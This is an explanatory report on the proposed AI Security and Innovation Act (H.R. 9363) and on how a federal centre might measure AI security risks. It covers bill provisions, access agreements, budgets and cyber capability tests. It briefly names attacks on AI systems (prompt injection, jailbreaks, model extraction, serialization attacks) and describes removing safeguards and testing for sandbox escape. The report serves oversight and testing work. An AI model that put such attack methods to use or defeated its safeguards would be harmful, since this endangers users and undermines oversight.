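# Measuring national security and economic security risks from artificial intelligence systems: what a federal measurement mandate would involve

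## The proposed mandate and what it means to measure a risk

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is a bill before the US Congress that would order a federal centre to "measure risks related to artificial intelligence systems", including risks to national and economic security. The centre would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. NIST already runs a small office that tests AI systems, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The bill would establish that office in statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

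The systems that prompt such a bill are mostly large models trained on text and computer code. They write software, operate other programs and answer technical questions, and an ability that helps an engineer can also help somebody break into a network or work on a biological weapon. CAISI and its closest foreign counterpart, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), study these risks by giving a system tasks and grading the results. Economic security is a looser term that can cover anything from stolen trade secrets to dependence on a rival country's technology.

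The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that it continued under the Trump administration with a new mission statement and a new name, which it received in June 2025.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. On 25 June the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology voted 29 to 0 to send it to the full House. Members put off a decision on funding. Obernolte called the $20 million a year in the text "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment to raise it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In mid-November the American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed no action after the committee vote.

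Bills that stall on their own sometimes become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water-projects bill and a forestry bill as whole divisions. H.R. 9363 is not one of the Act's nine divisions, and the Act's title on research and testing has no section creating the centre, though the division headed "Other Matters" could still include a shorter provision.

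### What the centre would have to do

The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a full replacement for the bill, dated 22 June. According to the committee's record of the meeting, members adopted it with three additions: work on standards for agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), research on how to explain a model's outputs, and a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. The rest of the bill is in the 22 June text, which predates these additions.

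Under that text, the director would evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, defined by a list in defence procurement law as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Developers anywhere else could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. The text names cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as subjects for those tests.

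A separate duty concerns attacks on the AI systems themselves. The director would evaluate and improve defences against seven kinds:

- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model, so that the code runs when someone loads it;
- model tampering, which alters the model;
- data leakage, which exposes information that the system has taken in;
- adversarial prompt injection, which plants instructions in a web page or document that the system will read;
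- model extraction, which copies a model by sending it a great many queries;
- jailbreaks, which word a request so that the model drops its trained refusals;
- supply chain attacks, which compromise a component that the developer obtained from somebody else.

"Risks related to artificial intelligence systems" therefore covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. A jailbreak belongs to both categories, since an attacker may defeat a model's refusals so they can use it against someone else.

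The director would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries at capability milestones the director chooses, support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards for testing, and run a measurement research programme to "benchmark the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems over time. The Secretary of Commerce would report to Congress each year on the centre's budget, goals and metrics, on international competition, and on new capabilities that may affect national or economic security. The centre would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement power. Chairman Brian Babin listed this limit among the bill's highlights in a House Science Committee statement. The section would lapse five years after enactment.

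Besides measuring risk, the centre must support activities to ensure continued American leadership in AI. That task gives it a stake in how American systems perform in its comparisons, so readers will want to see enough of the method to judge whether the stake affected the results.

The opening order is to measure risks, but the duties that are supposed to carry it out are mostly about capabilities and defences. The words "likelihood" and "harm" do not appear anywhere in the 22 June text. The "metrics" in the annual report are for guiding and evaluating the centre's own activities, so a count of systems tested would qualify. The centre could perform every duty without estimating how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. The drafters may have intended this, since a testing office already knows how to examine capabilities.

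The bill does not define "national security risk" or "economic security risk", and it prescribes no method for measuring either. There is a reasonable case for leaving these out, because methods of testing AI go out of date quickly and Congress would find it hard to keep amending a statute that specified one. But two directors could then meet the same requirement with very different work. One might publish scores on hacking exercises, and the other might estimate the yearly losses from AI-assisted hacking. The bill gives Congress no standard for choosing between them.

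### Which systems count

Most of the duties apply to a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term the centre would have to define. This narrower category matters because the bill's general definition of an AI system includes any software, hardware, tool or service that operates even partly using AI, such as a spam filter. The director would have 180 days from enactment to publish a definition identifying the "characteristics and capabilities" of systems with national or economic security implications, in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary of Commerce has three months to appoint the director, so a director appointed at the deadline would have about 90 days left to publish the definition.

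An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) of 16 June, used "covered frontier system" instead. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general models at a given time. Without that word, the centre could more easily include a narrow tool, such as a model that only designs proteins, if the tool mattered enough to security.

Other rules have set comparable thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. But compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming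 less reliable. Better training methods produce the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. A finished model can also gain ability when someone gives it tools or more time to work on a problem. For a Chinese model, the centre would often have to estimate the figure.

Obernolte's broader proposal with Representative Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also includes a threshold for the developer's size. Its binding requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. A revenue threshold makes sense for a law that imposes paperwork on companies, because auditors can check revenue and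 small firms escape the burden. But it is a poor guide to which systems should be tested, because a state-funded laboratory with no sales, or a group that gives its models away, could fall below the threshold with a model as capable as any on the market.

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a frontier model by its capabilities, as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously endanger national security, national economic security or the public's health and safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from several agencies and from outside government, would develop technical evaluations to decide which capabilities meet that description. Defining frontier models by capability comes closest to what the public cares about. The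 phrase "could be modified" also covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adjust, because an outsider may be able to add an ability or remove a protection after release.

The problem with a capability threshold is that nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone has tested the model. Under Warner's bill, the provider of a frontier model must give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. A developer would have to either test its model against the board's criteria or guess whether the obligation applied.

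A poorly drawn definition of covered systems would do less harm under H.R. 9363, because developers enter agreements voluntarily and the director may evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", covered or not. The definition could therefore have two stages, with compute or a developer's record as a simple way to identify candidates and capability tests to decide which are covered. Someone would still have to decide how much ability, at which tasks, amounts to a security implication. No test can determine that by itself, because it depends on what people could do with the ability and what would happen if they did.

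### Quantities, scores and risks

In NIST's traditional work, "measure" has a strict meaning. A laboratory measures the mass of a steel block by comparing it, through a series of calibrated weights, with the fixed definition of the kilogram. It reports the result as a number with a unit and an uncertainty. Another laboratory with a different balance should get the same answer to within that uncertainty. The block's mass does not depend on whether anyone weighs it, or why.

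Suppose an AI system solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises. The exercises and their scoring rule form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. The 60% score describes how one system performed on one benchmark under one test setup, and it has no unit. A score of 60% on an easier benchmark might reflect much less ability. Going from 60% to 70% may also take a far bigger improvement than going from 20% to 30%, if the remaining exercises are the hard ones.

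A system's test results depend heavily on the set-up. Testers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a system can do by trying different prompts, connecting it to tools and giving it more time or computing power. Capability means what the system can do with the best possible elicitation. An ordinary score is therefore usually a minimum, and a failed exercise may show only that the testers did not try hard enough. However, if the answers were in the system's training data, its score can overstate what it would do on a new problem.

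Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and nearly worthless for another. The 60% is fairly good evidence that the system can solve exercises like these. It is weaker evidence that the system could break into a water utility, because a real network is larger and messier than an exercise and has people watching it. It is weaker still as evidence that the country's water supply is in more danger than last year. Running the test a thousand times would make the 60% more precise, but it would not change how well the score supports any of these conclusions.

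Risk consists of what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how much harm it would do. Most of these events have not happened, so analysts have to estimate the risk from test results, records of past attacks, intelligence and expert judgement. The estimate also depends on things outside the AI system. If every water utility in the country repaired its control software tomorrow, the risk from an AI model would fall even though its score on hacking exercises stayed the same.

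The order in H.R. 9363 to "measure risks" is workable if it means estimating them by an open method with honest error ranges. Inflation, like risk, cannot be read directly off an instrument. Statisticians can measure it because they have agreed on a basket of goods, a way of collecting prices and a rule for combining them, and because they publish these conventions with the figure. AI testing does not yet have an equivalent of the agreed basket, and the bill leaves the director to assemble one.

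### From capability to harm

Suppose a hostile group wants to use an AI system to attack a water utility. The system must be capable of useful help, and the group must have access to a version that will provide it. The group must then attempt the attack, and the attack must succeed before customers lose water. Laboratories can measure some of these steps much better than others.

| Link | Question in the water utility case | What a laboratory test can observe |
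|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system find and exploit flaws in the control software? | A good deal, on copies or simulations of such software |
| Access by an attacker | Can a hostile group get the system to help? | Part of it: how hard the safeguards are to defeat, though not who has defeated them |
| Attempt | Does the group decide to attack? | Nothing |
| Success | Does the attack work against the real utility and its staff? | Part of it, in simulated networks or in trials with human participants |
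| Harm | How many people lose water, for how long, and at what cost? | Nothing |

A little arithmetic shows how much the unobserved links matter. In the simplest version,

expected harm per year = *n* × *a* × *t* × *s* × *h*

where *n* is the number of hostile groups, *a* the share of them with usable access to the system, *t* the share of those that attempt an attack in a given year (one attempt each), *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm of a success. Take some invented figures: 200 groups, half with access, 2% of those attempting an attack each year, a 10% chance of success and $50 million of harm each time. That gives two attempts a year, 0.2 successes and an expected harm of $10 million.

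The AI system accounts for only part of the $10 million. If the same groups would have made the same attempts with ordinary tools and succeeded 4% of the time, the expected harm without the system would have been $4 million, and the system accounts for the other $6 million. Analysts call the improvement in what people can do, here a rise in the success rate from 4% to 10%, "uplift". Testing the system alone does not measure uplift, because such a test leaves out what the attackers could have done without the system.

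Suppose laboratory work narrows the chance of success to between 8% and 12%. If everything else is known, the estimate is then between $8 million and $12 million. But suppose nobody knows whether 0.2% or 20% of the groups with access will attempt an attack in a given year. Even if the chance of success is exactly 10%, the estimate then runs from $1 million to $100 million, and more testing of the model would not narrow that range.

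Capability, which has no term of its own in the formula, acts mainly through the chance of success. It can also raise the number of attempts, since people who expect to succeed are more likely to try, and it can raise the harm by letting an attacker hit several utilities at once. Anyone who adjusts only one term for a higher test score will probably underestimate the change in risk.

The chain is also why a negative test result can be more informative than a positive one. If testers have worked hard at elicitation and the system still offers nothing beyond what a search engine would, its uplift on that route is close to zero, no matter how many groups want to attack or how fragile the utility is. A finding that the system can help is much less conclusive, because all the later links are still uncertain. The negative finding depends on the quality of the elicitation, and it no longer holds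 once somebody finds a better way to use the same model.

Some of the risks in the bill do not fit the chain. An AI agent that damages a network by mistake involves no attacker, and the relevant access is the permissions its owner gave it. Dependence on a foreign supplier can hurt an economy without any single event that counts as an attempt. The bill's named threats mostly concern misuse, however, which the five links fit well enough, and the links show where the centre would need outside help. The director must consult the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and members of the intelligence community, which are better placed than any testing laboratory to know which groups are planning attacks and what the loss of a utility would cost. The 22 June text does not oblige those agencies to provide figures.

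## Getting access to AI systems: agreements, legal powers, staff and money

Most of the strongest American models run only on computers that the developer controls, and outsiders send requests to them over the internet. To test these models, the government could open an account like any other customer. But it would then see each model only after release, with all its safeguards (the trained refusals and filters meant to stop misuse) switched on, and the developer could read its test questions. For better access, the government needs either a law that compels the developer to provide it or the developer's consent, which H.R. 9363 relies on.

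### The company agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Developers let CAISI test models before and after public release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

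AI models are worth testing both before and after release. If testers find a problem before release, the developer can still fix it easily, and officials learn about a new ability before outsiders have it. But developers often keep adjusting a model until launch, so the version CAISI tests may differ from the one customers get. A second test after release checks the version customers use, and it can include better prompts and tools that users have discovered since.

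According to NIST, developers also "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, testers cannot tell from the refusal whether it knows the answer, which an attacker who got past the refusal would find out. Testers can find out by using a version without safeguards. They still need the ordinary version to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Because "frequently" implies that developers sometimes hold these versions back, a published score should state which version CAISI tested, so that readers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

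Some tests require knowledge that a standards agency does not have. Grading an answer about nuclear weapon design requires classified knowledge, and even the question may be secret. CAISI therefore convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests and give CAISI regular feedback through the taskforce. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, which generally requires secure computers and staff with security clearances. Classified testing is slower, because a developer's engineers cannot help with a failed run unless they also have clearances, and it limits what CAISI can publish.

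The public knows little about how well these arrangements work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the original OpenAI and Anthropic agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or cover every frontier company. NIST did not break down the figure of 40 evaluations by company or subject, so it could include both a month's work on a new model and a quick check of an old one.

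### Models that anyone can download

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission because it can run the model on its own machines, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Downloading a model is in some ways the best kind of access for measurement. The downloaded file never changes, so another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model a year later, whereas a developer may alter or withdraw a closed model at any time. The developer cannot see the test questions. Testers can also do what a determined attacker would, such as retraining the model to remove its refusals.

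The main drawback is that, unless the developer cooperates, CAISI gets the model on the same day as everyone else, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies if the tests reveal a serious risk. CAISI also has to pay for the hardware, and the largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run a single copy. The developer's online service may add tools or filters that the downloaded model lacks, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

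Closed models from China are the hardest case. CAISI can't download them and has no realistic prospect of an agreement with their developers, so it would have to test them through a customer account. It could easily underestimate what such a model can do, because it would be testing with the safeguards on and under any usage limits the developer set.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second way to get access to the models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" and gave most of the work to agencies other than NIST.

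The order leaves officials to define a covered frontier model. It told them to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, designates models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. Because designation depends only on cyber ability, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The centre could still include it as a covered system under H.R. 9363.

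Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

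The executive order's review period comes before release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before the public launch, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as a review 30 days before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered five would comply. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to the same article. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

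The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead on both the benchmarking and the framework. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult, and the order does not mention CAISI, although NIST had announced a month earlier that CAISI was industry's primary point of contact for testing. The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If H.R. 9363 passed and the order stayed in force, two agencies would keep separate definitions of the models of concern, one of them classified, and a developer might have to deal with both.

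A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies would know the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Limits on sharing would matter for measurement because the UK AISI also tests American models before release. If the framework interfered with that testing, the US government would lose its best outside check on its own results.

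The order rules out using its framework to create a compulsory licence, but critics from different political camps doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar complaint. In June, before both were published, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers who remember this may well agree to more testing than the framework calls for. But informal pressure is a poor basis for measurement, because outsiders can't tell whether two developers gave the same access. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained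 that the standards for judging a model's risk were opaque, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

### Proposals for compulsory access

Several members of Congress want to make testing a legal duty instead of relying on developers' consent. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and some of its largest supercomputers. Any developer whose system was trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to take part before putting the system on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier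 AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would require each large frontier developer to hire a private auditor, a licensed "independent verification organization" certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They introduced the oversight part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the draft, auditors would check whether a company had met its transparency requirements, which include publishing a framework and reports on its models' risks. An auditor could pass a company for following its own procedures without measuring the model independently. Developers would also choose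 and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, so a lot would depend on how strictly CAISI certified the auditors.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September 2026, would have the NSA evaluate powerful AI models. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers would have to give the agency full access to these models before release so that it could assess how they could be used in cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Senator Warner's July bill also relies on the NSA.

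Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework under which NIST would write standards and a covered model could be released only after an independent audit confirmed that it met them (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). A week later, Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking for more rigorous federal testing, including tests of whether models can escape a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

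| Proposal | Who examines the system | Which systems or developers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The centre in NIST | Systems that the centre defines as covered | Nothing, unless it signs an agreement |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Nothing, unless it joins the framework |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Systems above a compute threshold | Submit to testing before release |
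| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Private auditors certified by CAISI | Large frontier developers | Hire an auditor and publish risk reports |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | NSA | The most powerful models | Give full access before release |
| Warner's bill | NSA | Models with dangerous capabilities | Give access 21 days before release |
| Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors using NIST standards | Covered models | Pass an audit before release |

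### Consent or compulsion

The first argument for voluntary access is speed. The office reached agreements with five leading developers without waiting for Congress, and it rewrote the first two when the administration's priorities changed. Voluntary agreements also give the office help that would be hard to require by law. A company's engineers know which tools and settings bring out a model's best performance, and they can explain why a test run failed. They have a reason to share this as long as the results give them free advice on their own product, but much less reason if the results could block a launch.

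The weakness of voluntary agreements is that a company can refuse, limit what it provides or withdraw. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, issued in June, accepted that good actors would work with the government, as Anthropic had over its Mythos model, but argued that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". A letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Congressional Research Service identified two other possible gaps in the executive order's scheme: the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks.

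Refusals also distort estimates of how common a problem is. Suppose ten developers each have one powerful model, six allow testing, and the centre finds a serious problem in one of the six. The centre then knows only that between one and five of the ten models have the problem, and testing the six more carefully would not narrow that range. Reporting that about one model in six has the problem would assume that the four untested models are like the others, when their developers may have refused because they expected bad results.

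Compulsory access would narrow it, at least for American developers, but would have its own drawbacks. Companies would have a reason to argue that their models fall below the threshold, or to provide only what the law requires. A duty to give "access" could be nearly useless if the company supplied a slow connection to a model that refused every question. The government would also hold more secrets worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern even about the voluntary scheme, which could concentrate sensitive model details in federal systems. And if tests were compulsory before release, any shortage of testers would delay the whole industry.

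A narrow legal duty combined with voluntary agreements would probably work best for measurement. The law could require a few things that are easy to check: a copy of the model close to its release version, a second version with reduced safeguards, enough computing power to run the tests, and a minimum number of days for testing. Everything else, including help from the company's engineers, could stay in the agreements. This arrangement would not cover developers in China. The government would not need the power to block a release, which is a separate and more contentious question.

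### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, but NIST may spend less. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 to $100 million. Bills of this kind normally only authorize spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to supply the money each year. Executive Order 14409 came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear what resources agencies would have for the order's benchmarking process.

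UK AISI is much bigger than CAISI. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year and had more than 100 technical staff. That funding is more than four times the figure in H.R. 9363, although the UK economy is about an eighth the size of the US economy. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because UK AISI spends part of its money on outside research grants, and CAISI can draw on NIST's laboratories and on experts from other agencies. But those experts have other jobs, and their agencies can recall them.

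Neither office publishes the cost of a single evaluation, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose a thorough study of one new model covers hacking, biology and chemistry, and the model's safeguards, and takes 15 people six weeks, or 90 person-weeks. At $6,000 per person-week, including overheads, staff would cost $540,000.

To estimate the computing cost, suppose the testers set 1,000 short tasks and 50 long ones, and run each ten times because a model's answers vary. If a short attempt costs $2 and a long one $200, computing costs $20,000 for the short tasks and $100,000 for the long ones. That brings the whole evaluation to $660,000. A trial with human participants, to measure how much the model helps them, would cost extra.

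| Yearly budget | Evaluations at $660,000 each | If each long attempt costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026 ceiling) | 15 | 6 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 30 | 12 |
| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 151 | 64 |

These numbers are based on the centre spending every dollar on evaluations, which its other duties under H.R. 9363 would rule out. The last column is there because AI systems now work on tasks for hours or days, often in teams, and testers have to let them do so to see what they can achieve. At $2,000 an attempt, the computing costs more than the staff. If the developer agreed to pay for the computing, the centre would save a lot of money but would depend more on the companies it tests.

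CAISI's record provides a partial check on the estimate. It completed about 40 evaluations in the 21 months after the first agreements. Even if it had spent $10 million a year, all of it on evaluations, each would have cost it less than $440,000. Either many of the evaluations were narrower than the one described here, or other agencies and the companies paid much of the cost.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. The centre would need 21 people working on one model to fit 90 person-weeks into the order's 30 days. If two developers delivered models in the same month, it would need 42. It could do less work on less important models, but it would have to decide which those were before testing them.

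Qualified people are also hard to hire. Someone who can judge whether an AI system has found a new way into a power company's network could earn several times a government salary at an AI company. The government can offer special pay, but to at most 15 experts. If a thorough evaluation needs five of them for six weeks, the 15 could staff about 24 evaluations a year, with no time left for designing new tests. The Senate's S. 3952 would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The extension would make it easier to plan ahead, but raising the cap would do more to increase the number of models the centre could test.

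## Testing what a system can do: cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons

To design a capability test, testers choose something harmful that a person might do with an AI system, such as breaking into a company's network, and build tasks that stand in for it. They give the model the tools it would need and a spending limit, switch off the developer's filters, run each task several times and grade the results to produce a score. Any of these choices can change the score.

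CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. The two institutes tested only hacking, and ran only some of their usual hacking tests, because of how the model was hosted.

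### Setting up the test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier about a model from another Chinese company, describes the procedure more fully. CAISI puts each model inside a simple program that lets the model run a command, read the result and choose the next command. A model needs such a program to carry out an attack rather than just describe one.

Testers also limit how much work a model can do on a task, usually by counting tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, counting everything the model wrote but only a fraction of what it read. It allowed 300 messages for longer work on an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw. A fixed limit lets testers compare models on equal terms, but real attackers set their own limits, and a model that ran out of tokens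 might have succeeded with more.

The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are separate filters that a developer runs around a model. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers train into the model itself, at least in the GLM-5.2 tests, so an attacker who removed them might be able to do more with a model than its score suggests.

### Puzzles and exploits

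The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the model can read the string only by exploiting the flaw. Software can check the answer, so grading takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. CAISI built its set from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform that Arizona State University developed.

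UK AISI has its own short tasks, sorted into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of these tasks and gave each model five attempts at each. Short tasks show which skills a model has, such as taking a program apart or breaking weak encryption. But they also give the model a big hint, because whoever wrote the task made sure there was a flaw to find.

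ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests in more depth how well a model can exploit a known flaw, but not whether it can discover one. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. Real attackers often work in a similar way, studying a newly released patch and then targeting people who haven't installed it.

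Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing any of the 41 exploits. CAISI explains that the benchmark has 16 flags for different stages of an exploit, and the score is the share of available flags that the model captures. The early flags are for steps like making the program crash. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

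For someone worried about attackers taking over computers, 0 against 20 is a more useful comparison than 32% against 76%. The partial credit still matters because a skilled hacker could let Kimi K3 do the early stages and then finish the exploit by hand. This would save time, but ExploitBench does not measure how much.

The choice of tasks can also change which model looks most dangerous. In CAISI's July report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%), but GPT-5.5 scored higher on the capture-the-flag challenges (71% to 66%). The same model's score on the same benchmark can also differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the July report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, so it is safer to compare models within a single report.

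### A simulated network

A real attack on a company takes many steps, and a model that is good at each step separately may still lose track partway through. Cyber ranges test whether a model can put the steps together. A range is a simulated network that experts build with deliberate weaknesses, arranged so that each step makes the next one possible.

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines on four connected networks. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

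| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which it achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's average of 17 steps includes the one attempt that reached the end, so the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. The steps differ in difficulty, and completing half of them does not mean achieving half of the attacker's goal.

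The single completion may matter more than the average. Ten attempts are too few to establish Kimi K3's success rate, but if it is one in ten, someone who ran the model 22 times would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

That arithmetic works only if failed attempts have no consequences, as in the range. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, the first clumsy attempt might get the attacker locked out. The range also starts with the attacker already inside the network, and its designers built in a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems, attacked by someone who directs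 the model and already has access. Plenty of real organisations fit that description, so the finding is still worrying.

Ranges and short tasks can give different impressions of the same model. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI gave the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also pointed out that when a model stalls, testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was bad at sticking to a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because, if the problem is planning, a general improvement in how models handle long tasks could suddenly make them much better attackers without any new hacking knowledge.

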